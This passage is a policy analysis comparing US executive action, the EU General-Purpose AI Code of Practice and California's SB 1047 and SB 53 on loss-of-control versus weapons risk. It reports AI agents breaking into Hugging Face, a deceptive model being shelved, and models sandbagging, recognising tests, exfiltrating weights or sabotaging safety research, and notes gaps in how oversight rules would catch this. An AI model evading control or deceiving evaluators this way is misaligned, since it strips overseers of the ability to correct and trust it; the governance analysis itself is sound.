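This comparison counts against the idea that biological testing grows into alignment testing by itself. CAISI tested for biological risk for two years, and its stated mandate did not widen. The British institute studied both biological risk and alignment from early on because it had permission and staff for both. Money and politics may each account for part of the difference. An American official proposing misalignment research in 2025 would have needed support from an administration that had just removed the word "safety" from CAISI's name.

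### The turn to cybersecurity

The White House took a stronger interest in frontier models because of the risk of hacking. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its cyber capabilities. Before that, the administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws.

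On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to let the government examine certain new models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service, a model qualifies as a "covered frontier model" because of its cyber capabilities, which agencies are to measure with classified tests. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens, or one that was deceptive, would fall outside the definition if it was poor at hacking.

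The review is voluntary, lasts up to 30 days and takes place before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days, and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives objected to the delay. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order says it creates no authority to require licences or permits. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

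In practice the government has intervened more than this suggests. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It suggests that Congress consider such action alongside the voluntary scheme when deciding whether to make testing compulsory.

The order also suggests how much the earlier institutions mattered. CAISI already had agreements with five leading developers, and its staff knew how to test their models. But the White House put the NSA first among the agencies developing the classified tests, and had NIST help design the arrangements for companies to disclose their models. CAISI's experience was presumably useful, but the White House acted because of the cyber danger, and intelligence agencies took the leading role.

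After the summer's incidents, loss of control became a reason for federal rules in its own right. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and tests before companies deploy models internally as well as externally. The signatories to the letter, published by ARI (2026), ranged from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They did not mention biological weapons, and based their case on AI agents escaping human oversight, accounts from whistleblowers and companies' lack of openness about unreleased models.

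The administration preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. In December the government's AI task force and the companies set dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, so a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine under the accord.

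### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month as the June order, went further than the White House by proposing mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Automated AI research is a concern because a model that can do the work of an AI company's researchers might speed up the development of its successors and leave people less time to check each one.

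His 2023 testimony put misuse first and treated it partly as practice for the more distant problem of control. He had been the most prominent advocate of starting with nearer risks, but in 2026 he wanted tests for all four risks under the same law. He no longer had much reason to put biology first, since he now expected the risks to arrive close together.

A company can support testing for a broad list of risks without supporting strong government powers. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. A company gives up very little by agreeing that testers should examine loss of control, but much more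 if a government can act on what they find.

### Three proposals in Congress

The House bill that Hashim had in mind was the FRONTIER Act. It began as the section on frontier models in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced the section as a separate bill on 23 July 2026, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts this seven weeks after the draft. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists four other sponsors, for a total of three from each party.

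The parent draft covered loss of control, but incompletely. In a report carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that, unlike the state laws it resembled, the draft did not count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident. A company might therefore have had to plan for loss of control without having to report one of its clearest warning signs.

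Mythos seems most likely to have prompted the draft, which appeared about two months after Anthropic announced the model. The attack on Hugging Face came too late to inspire the draft, but it may have helped the sponsors move quickly in July. Either way, the event that changed the debate was about hacking, and three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored a bill derived from one that had included loss of control.

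The original FRONTIER Act would have let the government suspend the development or deployment of a dangerous model. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill, though he and Trahan were still talking. The bill's bipartisan support may therefore depend more on whether it overrides state laws than on which risks it covers.

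Hashim and colleagues compare the revised bill with two newer proposals, FRONTIER and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both newer proposals rely on independent organisations to check the models.

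MONITOR would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official, which links the bill to the government's intervention over cyber capabilities. They describe it as a licensing system for advanced models in general and do not tie it to a particular danger. The bill's effect on loss-of-control risk would depend on what evaluators had to examine, and on whether a company could keep running a model internally after the government refused to license its release.

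The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, addresses that second problem directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. The liability provision closely fits what happened to Hugging Face, and the summer's incidents seem the most likely reason for it, although the sponsors may have had other cases in mind.

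SAFE also covers automated AI research. CAISI could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research and development. None of the provisions they single out depends on biological risk, yet SAFE is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party.

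The bill still gives some support to the idea that oversight institutions can be reused. Its drafters chose to give these powers to CAISI, which already has agreements with developers and experience of testing unreleased models, including for biological risk. This would be a lot to ask of an office whose published mandate still does not mention loss of control and whose budget IFP considered too small for its existing work. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to come into force, which would give CAISI some time to hire people.

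## The EU code of practice: loss of control beside weapons risk

The EU's first law covering frontier models, the AI Act, came into force on 1 August 2024. The US Congress was still debating its first such law in December 2026. The Act mostly regulates AI as a product, but it has a short chapter on general-purpose models. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

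The Act defines systemic risk broadly, in terms of effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It names biological weapons and loss of control in recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, and not in the articles that impose these duties. Recitals create no duties themselves, but officials and courts use them to interpret the articles that do.

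### Recital 110 and where its wording came from

Recital 110 lists dangers that international approaches had already identified. It starts with intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". CBRN risks come next, including how a model might lower the barriers to developing or acquiring weapons. The list also includes hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation and harm to privacy.

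EU legislators took nearly all of this from elsewhere. The phrase about control comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at a summit in Britain on 1 November 2023. Most of the other items closely follow the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, published two days earlier. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the AI Act as inspired by the G7 code. The G7 had borrowed from voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. Those commitments included self-replication and help with biological weapons in the same short list of things to test for.

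Both dangers were therefore in international texts before the AI Act's negotiators reached their deal in December 2023. The Bletchley Declaration did give biology some extra emphasis by expressing special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But it mentioned misuse and loss of control in the same sentence, and the recital repeated the pairing.

### From six risks to four

European standards bodies normally write the technical detail of EU product law. CSIS says that process would have taken too long for rules due to apply within a year, in a field with few settled practices. The Act therefore provided for a Code of Practice, which independent experts would draft with help from companies, academics and civil society. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for these rules, chose the experts. About 1,000 people attended the first meeting in September 2024. Only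 4 percent were model developers, but developers also had their own workshops with the AI Office, where CSIS expected the frankest discussions.

The drafters published three drafts before the final text. Each one listed the risks that every signatory would have to assess.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
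| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Discrimination | Listed | Listed | Moved to a secondary list | On a secondary list |

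Loss of control was on the list from the start, but the November draft covered it in only one vague sentence, about being unable to control powerful autonomous models. Later drafts were more specific. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), which the European Commission dates to 19 December, added evading oversight and a tendency to deceive. It also placed automated AI research under loss of control, on the grounds that such research could lead to unpredictable new models.

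The second draft also explained how the drafters had chosen the risks. They considered whether a risk met the Act's definition of systemic risk, and they favoured risks that could cause harm quickly or irreversibly, that major international documents recognised, and that developers could assess. The documents named included the G7 code and the interim version of the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. The drafters also looked for existing work showing that at least part of the risk could be assessed. They evidently thought loss of control met this standard, although tests for it were much less mature than those for biological risks.

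In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) restored the name "loss of control" because stakeholders had found it clearer. It also moved discrimination to a secondary list. The drafters said they took discrimination and similar harms seriously, but believed the main list should focus on risks specific to the most capable models and that other EU laws dealt better with the rest.

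The final text listed CBRN first and loss of control second, ahead of cyber offence, which had come first in all three drafts. It also defined loss of control more practically, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model creating or improving other AI systems on its own.

### Who objected

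The first draft of the Code already included loss of control, so no campaign was needed to add it. Some of the chairs and vice-chairs had been interested in the risk for years. Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was vice-chair of the group on governance. Their presence may have helped keep the risk on the list, though recital 110 had already given the drafters a good reason to include it.

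Most of the public pressure was against prioritising CBRN and loss-of-control risks. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group in Brussels, objected that the first draft put speculative dangers ahead of harms that were already happening. It saw little evidence that models added much CBRN risk beyond that of existing technology, and it called loss of control "fuzzily conceptualised". It wanted a broader entry on discrimination and new entries on privacy and sexual abuse imagery. It also asked the drafters to list the least speculative risks first or make clear that the order had no significance.

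The third draft went in the opposite direction on discrimination. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that recital 110 also names bias and privacy, so the recital alone could not justify the drafters' shorter list. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), added that the draft diverged from the international scientific report, which listed harm to fundamental rights as a risk of general-purpose AI.

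The groups were right about the recital, but the drafters' distinction was still reasonable. Fairly weak models can discriminate, and Europe has data protection law and other rules that apply to discrimination. The risk of loss of control grows as models become more capable, and the EU had no other law designed for it.

The AI company Hugging Face opposed compulsory assessment of CBRN, manipulation and loss of control, three of the four risks in the third draft. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted the fourth, cyber offence, as concrete and measurable. On biology it quoted *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the review that had found no immediate danger from the models of 2024. It considered loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. The company argued that without a scientific consensus on how to assess these risks, small open developers could not show that they had been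 diligent, while large companies could produce results that merely looked relevant. It suggested moving the three risks to the secondary list, at least until a review in two years.

Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's view of what was plausible now looks mistaken, but its point about measurement is still valid for misalignment.

CDT Europe and Hugging Face both treated CBRN risks and loss of control as speculative, so including biological risk did little to win their support for a broader Code. Other opposition was about cost and complexity. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that parts of the draft were too complicated and went beyond the AI Act.

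### One model through the process

The final Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) was published on 10 July 2025. Suppose a company that has signed it is training a model to write software and help with biology research. The company must have a written framework for managing systemic risk and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. During training, it runs light tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing. At a minimum, it must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the EU market.

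The company has to look for any systemic risks its model might pose, and it must always include the four specified ones, so it has to assess loss of control even if it considers the idea far-fetched. It must then write scenarios for each risk. For CBRN, one scenario might be a user with little training who gets help making a known pathogen. For loss of control, it might be a copy of the model that sabotages safety research inside the company.

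For each risk, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The tests must be at least state of the art. The chapter's examples of methods suit both risks. Question sets and uplift studies are obvious choices for biology. For loss of control, the company could use simulations or "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it.

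The chapter is unusually detailed about misalignment as a source of risk. It lists ten propensities, including misalignment with human intent, disregard for the law, harmful resistance to having goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems. But it does not require companies to test for each one. A company must test the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances include access to tools and computing power). Because of the "and/or", a company could argue that capability tests are enough for a particular risk.

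The rules on how to test are firmer. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise deception during evaluations, including sandbagging. This also protects the biological results. Test results must also be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. This is very hard to achieve for loss of control if the model often recognises tests. The chapter leaves the method to the company, but suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world and using a variety of environments.

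Testers must get the access their work requires, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. These terms are much better than those Jurkovic and colleagues had when they reviewed Anthropic's misalignment report, relying on the company's own account.

Independent evaluators must also test the model for each risk, with two exceptions. One applies if the company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception is likely to matter more for loss of control, because fewer people have experience testing for it.

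The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk, and the company must not know of any difference, including in propensities, that would materially raise the risk. A model that was more deceptive than its predecessor could still qualify if the company had not noticed the difference.

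The chapter's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable fit CBRN better than loss of control. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Adding propensities or other measures is optional. The company can use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable, but only for other systemic risks.

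A biological tier is fairly easy to write, for example "can guide a novice through making a known pathogen". For loss of control, a company might write "can copy its own weights out of the company and keep running" or "can do the work of an AI research team". These are sensible warning signs, but they do not distinguish a capable model that follows instructions from an equally capable one that deceives its users. Tiers based only on capability would not have detected the problems that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

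The December 2024 draft was more flexible, allowing companies to define tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or a combination. Requiring companies to use capabilities made the tiers easier to measure and compare, which probably seemed worth the lost flexibility in 2025. The requirement worked less well once the main question about some models was what they would tend to do with abilities they clearly had.

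Misalignment can still affect the decision indirectly. After comparing the model with its tiers, the company must justify its conclusion that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests are weak or someone, or the model itself, defeats the safeguards. If the model can already escape, the company would probably have to argue that the model is unlikely to try or would not get far. Anthropic makes similar arguments in its risk reports.

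If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed with development, sale or use until it has dealt with the problem. "Use" explicitly includes the company's own use, so on paper the rule covers what the company does with a model internally, which a rule triggered by release would not.

The code requires safeguards to be appropriate and to hold up against people trying to defeat them, for example by retraining the model or jailbreaking it. That wording suits biological misuse, where someone is trying to get round the safeguards. The code suggests measures such as filtering what users ask, teaching the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users. A few of its suggestions are closer to misalignment, such as removing training data that might teach a model to give misleading accounts of its reasoning, and defending against a model's ability to undermine its other safeguards.

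The security rules are more definite. The chapter counts AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The company must reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights, by running it in a sandbox or by other means that achieve the same objective. It must also guard against sabotage of training and use. There would be little reason for these rules if the only concern were a terrorist asking a chatbot for help.

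The company must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the EU market. The Office can allow up to 15 business days' delay if the company first provides an interim version. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must include all relevant test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check the company's interpretation. A separate commitment covers the reporting of serious incidents.

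Some of the information the code requires is particularly useful for judging the risk of loss of control. The company must describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or test other models, and how it plans to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months. It must also report developments that affect risk more generally, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. For its most capable models on the market, it normally updates the report at least every six months.

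But the AI Office may not get all this until the model goes on sale, and a company could use the model internally for months before then. The third draft asked companies to "consider" notifying the AI Office when they began significant internal use of a large model they did not intend to sell in Europe. The final chapter has no equivalent provision. A signatory must manage the risks of using a model internally, but the AI Office may know nothing about that model at the time.

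### Legal status and signatories

The Code is voluntary. Signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties and must show compliance in some other way. The Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply.

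By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an online summary. Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers loss of control, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright, which do not address catastrophic risk. No Chinese developer was on the initial list of signatories.

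Refusing to sign may have carried little risk at first, because the Commission could not yet enforce the duties. That changed on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission can now demand documents and information from developers. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using the developer's programming interface or the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

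These powers apply equally to both risks, so the Commission can investigate signs of misalignment without first showing that a model could help make a weapon. This puts the AI Office in a much stronger position than CAISI, which relies on voluntary agreements. But the AI Office's most drastic powers concern whether a model can be on the EU market. If a company had kept a model like GPT-6.1 Astra for its own use after cancelling the launch, there would have been nothing to withdraw. The Commission might still demand safeguards, but it would first have to establish that the Act applied to a model never placed on the market.

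### How equal the duties are

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, count the Code among the legal frameworks that oblige developers to assess and mitigate loss of control. That description is fair, because signatories must apply every step to loss of control that they apply to CBRN risks, including outside evaluation and a report to the AI Office. The chapter has more detail on misalignment than on biology. It defines deception, lists misaligned propensities and requires protection against a model exfiltrating its own weights.

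The Code does not specify how much uplift or deception is too much. Developers choose and justify their own tiers for both weapons risk and loss of control. METR (2025) published an example of a framework that a developer might write. It draws mainly on the Code and combines sample wording with placeholder sections.

The Code requires the same procedures for CBRN and misalignment, but they protect less well against misalignment because developers have established tests and safeguards only for CBRN. Much of this difference is due to the state of the science, which the drafters could not have fixed. But they chose to make propensities optional in the tiers, and a future version of the Code could change that.

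An update to the code could require each developer to set a limit on deceptive or unauthorised actions, measured as well as current methods allow, and to explain any increase in such actions over its previous model. The limit would be imperfect because models can recognise when they are being tested, but the developer would still have to act on a bad result. The AI Office could also ask for a report when a model enters widespread internal use, which the third draft nearly suggested.

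Of the three explanations, joint inclusion best fits the drafting history. Every published version that covered weapons also covered loss of control, and the pairing goes back through recital 110 to the texts of 2023. The drafters did not present loss of control as an extension of biological testing. A separate cause is hard to find, because the final Code came out a year before the incidents of 2026. Alarm about biology may have helped to produce the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code, but those texts also covered problems of control or self-replication.

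Work on biological misuse may have had more influence on the Code's method. The second draft refers to "if-then" requirements, which Karnofsky had illustrated with weapons. Company policies had also applied such rules to autonomy, so biology was not the only source. But the final Code's capability tiers follow the same pattern and fit weapons much better than misalignment.

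## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California began work on a law for frontier models a year before the EU's drafters first met. In September 2023 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline, SB 294, to get comments before he wrote a full bill. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* cites early signs that language models could make it easier to misuse biology and chemical weapons, but gives no comparable example of a model escaping control. Under the outline, developers would still have had to test for harm from "unintended consequences" as well as from malicious use, and Wiener had consulted the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, studies misalignment.

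### Autonomous conduct was in the first draft

Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. The successive texts collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the first version already covered harm done by a model acting on its own. It listed mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and $500 million of damage from a model autonomously doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The legislature revised the wording several times but kept autonomous conduct in the bill, and SB 53 included it again the following year.

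| | SB 1047, first version | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Creating or using one, with mass casualties | Same | Expert-level help with creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | By a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by a model | Any crime committed autonomously | Serious enough crimes, with limited human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
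| Evading control | Not a listed harm | Not a listed harm | Listed |
| Comparable harms not named | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Damage threshold, apart from casualties | $500 million | $500 million | More than $1 billion |

Other parts of the first version also dealt with control. If a developer could not show that a model would be safe, it had to be able to shut the model down completely before training it. It also could not train the model if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" would use dangerous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. The corresponding rule on release mentioned only individuals. So the bill covered the possibility that a model might cause harm on its own during development, before any customer had access to it.

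A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047* that February noticed the same emphasis, remarking that many of the provisions were useful against misalignment but not against misuse. The reader's main example was a full shutdown, which would be a drastic response to one customer asking about pathogens but an obvious one to a model that had stopped following instructions.

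SB 1047's opening findings warned of new threats if AI was not "properly subject to human controls", but their examples were biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Mowshowitz thought the findings had missed an opportunity to mention existential risk.

Descriptions of the bill varied in the same way. In August, Fortune (2024) said the bill was about people using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), a hostile assessment published the month the bill was introduced, had described it as also aimed at systems "going rogue". Supporters said much the same, and the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) included a model's "own autonomous actions" in its short definition of critical harm.

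The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047*, which its members received before their vote in June, presented the bill as a response to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". The phrase came from a letter by current and former employees of AI companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation had published the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, co-sponsored the bill.

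### The veto and the working group

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom did not object to covering either risk. In his veto message, quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he criticised the bill for applying only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security as a good example of this approach.

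After the governor vetoed SB 1047, biological risk might have been expected to take priority over other AI risks, and a cautious sponsor could have returned with a bill about CBRN weapons alone. The governor had asked for evidence, the federal guidance he praised dealt with misuse, and tests for help with weapons were far better than tests for misalignment.

Newsom appointed a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that policymakers consider marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. It also compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. Because developers know the most about their own models, the group wanted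 them to disclose more of what they know, and it favoured incident reporting, independent evaluation and whistleblower protections.

The working group warned of a loss of control, in which sufficiently capable systems might become deceptive and evade the mechanisms meant to keep them safe. It concluded that oversight had to cover testing and safety controls inside companies, and added that rules on internal use were common for other high-risk technologies. The committee quoted this passage, whose reasoning did not depend on biological weapons, to explain why SB 53 should require reports on internal use.

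### What SB 53 gave up

The final version of SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company with such a model could not have used it to write the company's own software. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction.

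SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster, as the digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in that form. The duties to publish safety plans and report incidents came later, in the Assembly, and Senator Scott Wiener presented them as a way to carry out the recommendations of the governor's working group on frontier AI.

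Amendments weakened even these duties. One amendment required independent audits from 2030, but a later one removed the requirement, although the working group had stressed independent evaluation. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer, dropped the requirement that developers publish their assessments of risk from internal use, and narrowed the incidents that companies must report.

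Another amendment removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee pointed out that this left outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected. They are among the few people who might discover that an unreleased model is deceiving its developer.

The bill still covered both loss of control and weapons, but the cuts took away most of the means the state would have had to act on either risk.

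### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by combining an amount of harm with something that a model does. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

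- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Only SB 53's weapons clause is mainly about misuse. SB 1047 also covered a person who used a model's precise instructions to attack critical infrastructure, but under SB 53 a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful supervision, which excludes attacks where a hacker directs every step. Its cyberattack provision therefore focuses more on autonomy than SB 1047's did.

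The clause on evading control is also broader than anything in SB 1047's list of harms. It does not require the model to commit a crime, and it covers an agent that escapes a customer's control as well as one that escapes the company's. It has no motive requirement, which is sensible because a prosecutor would struggle to prove what a model was trying to do.

The threshold is harder to apply to loss of control. A biological attack that injured more than 50 people would probably be one identifiable event, while a rogue system might do its damage slowly. If it stole $2 million from each of 600 companies over several months, the total would be $1.2 billion, but lawyers could dispute whether the thefts were a single incident. A model that quietly sabotaged safety research might cause no measurable damage until much later.

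The definition concerns risk, however, so developers need not wait for the damage to occur. If a model escapes a test environment and does little harm, its developer should still ask whether the same behaviour could meet the threshold elsewhere, a judgement the company makes itself.

The law excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This limits the weapons clause to roughly what the uplift studies tried to measure. The exclusion matters little for a model that acts on its own, because the danger there comes from the model's actions rather than the information in its answers.

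### Who has to comply

A company is a "frontier developer" once it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Most duties related to control apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must still report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish a basic report when they release a model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and supported languages.

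The revenue test spares start-ups, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made this objection in a joint letter, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The business groups wanted lighter penalties and less reporting, not a stricter law, but they were right that the test could miss a capable model.

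SB 53 also leaves out specialised biological tools. The law covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, and it has no lower computing threshold for biology like the one in President Biden's executive order. The DNA model Evo 2 would fail both tests. Newsom had mentioned small, specialised models in his veto message. If concern about biological weapons had been driving the bill, this would have been an obvious gap to close.

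### Duties that begin before release

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight.

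California's duties still apply if a company cancels the launch of a model like GPT-6.1 Astra but keeps it for its own researchers, a case that the EU's rules might miss. The company's framework covers the model from the start, and must include a review of risks and safeguards before the company decides to use a model extensively inside the organisation. Employees who work on these risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them.

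The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. It must publish a report on a model's risks only when it makes the model available to others. If it never does, the confidential summaries may be the state's main source of information about the model.

These duties extend well beyond requirements triggered by a model's release, and they are better suited to addressing loss of control than misuse. An employee could misuse an internal model, but the only example of internal risk named in the framework is a model that evades oversight. The committee justified the summaries by saying that the most serious risks might emerge well before deployment.

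It is unclear how much the state will learn. The law calls for summaries of "any assessment", so officials get only a condensed version of whatever work the company chose to do. A company that did no assessment would probably be violating its own framework, but one that did a superficial assessment might not be. The law also doesn't define "extensively", so two companies using equally dangerous models internally could reach different conclusions about when their reviews were due.

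The summaries go to an agency whose expertise is in earthquakes, fires and other emergencies. It must restrict access to staff who specifically need the information, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The law provides for an annual anonymised report on incidents but not on these assessments. The trade groups thought the quarterly schedule unnecessary and feared that hackers or foreign governments would try to steal the documents. Secrecy is a reasonable response to that danger, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the quality of the summaries.

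Unlike the EU's code, SB 53 does not require a company to let outsiders test its models. The company must explain its approach to outside evaluation in its framework, and its release report must include the extent of outsiders' involvement, but the company could honestly report that they did very little.

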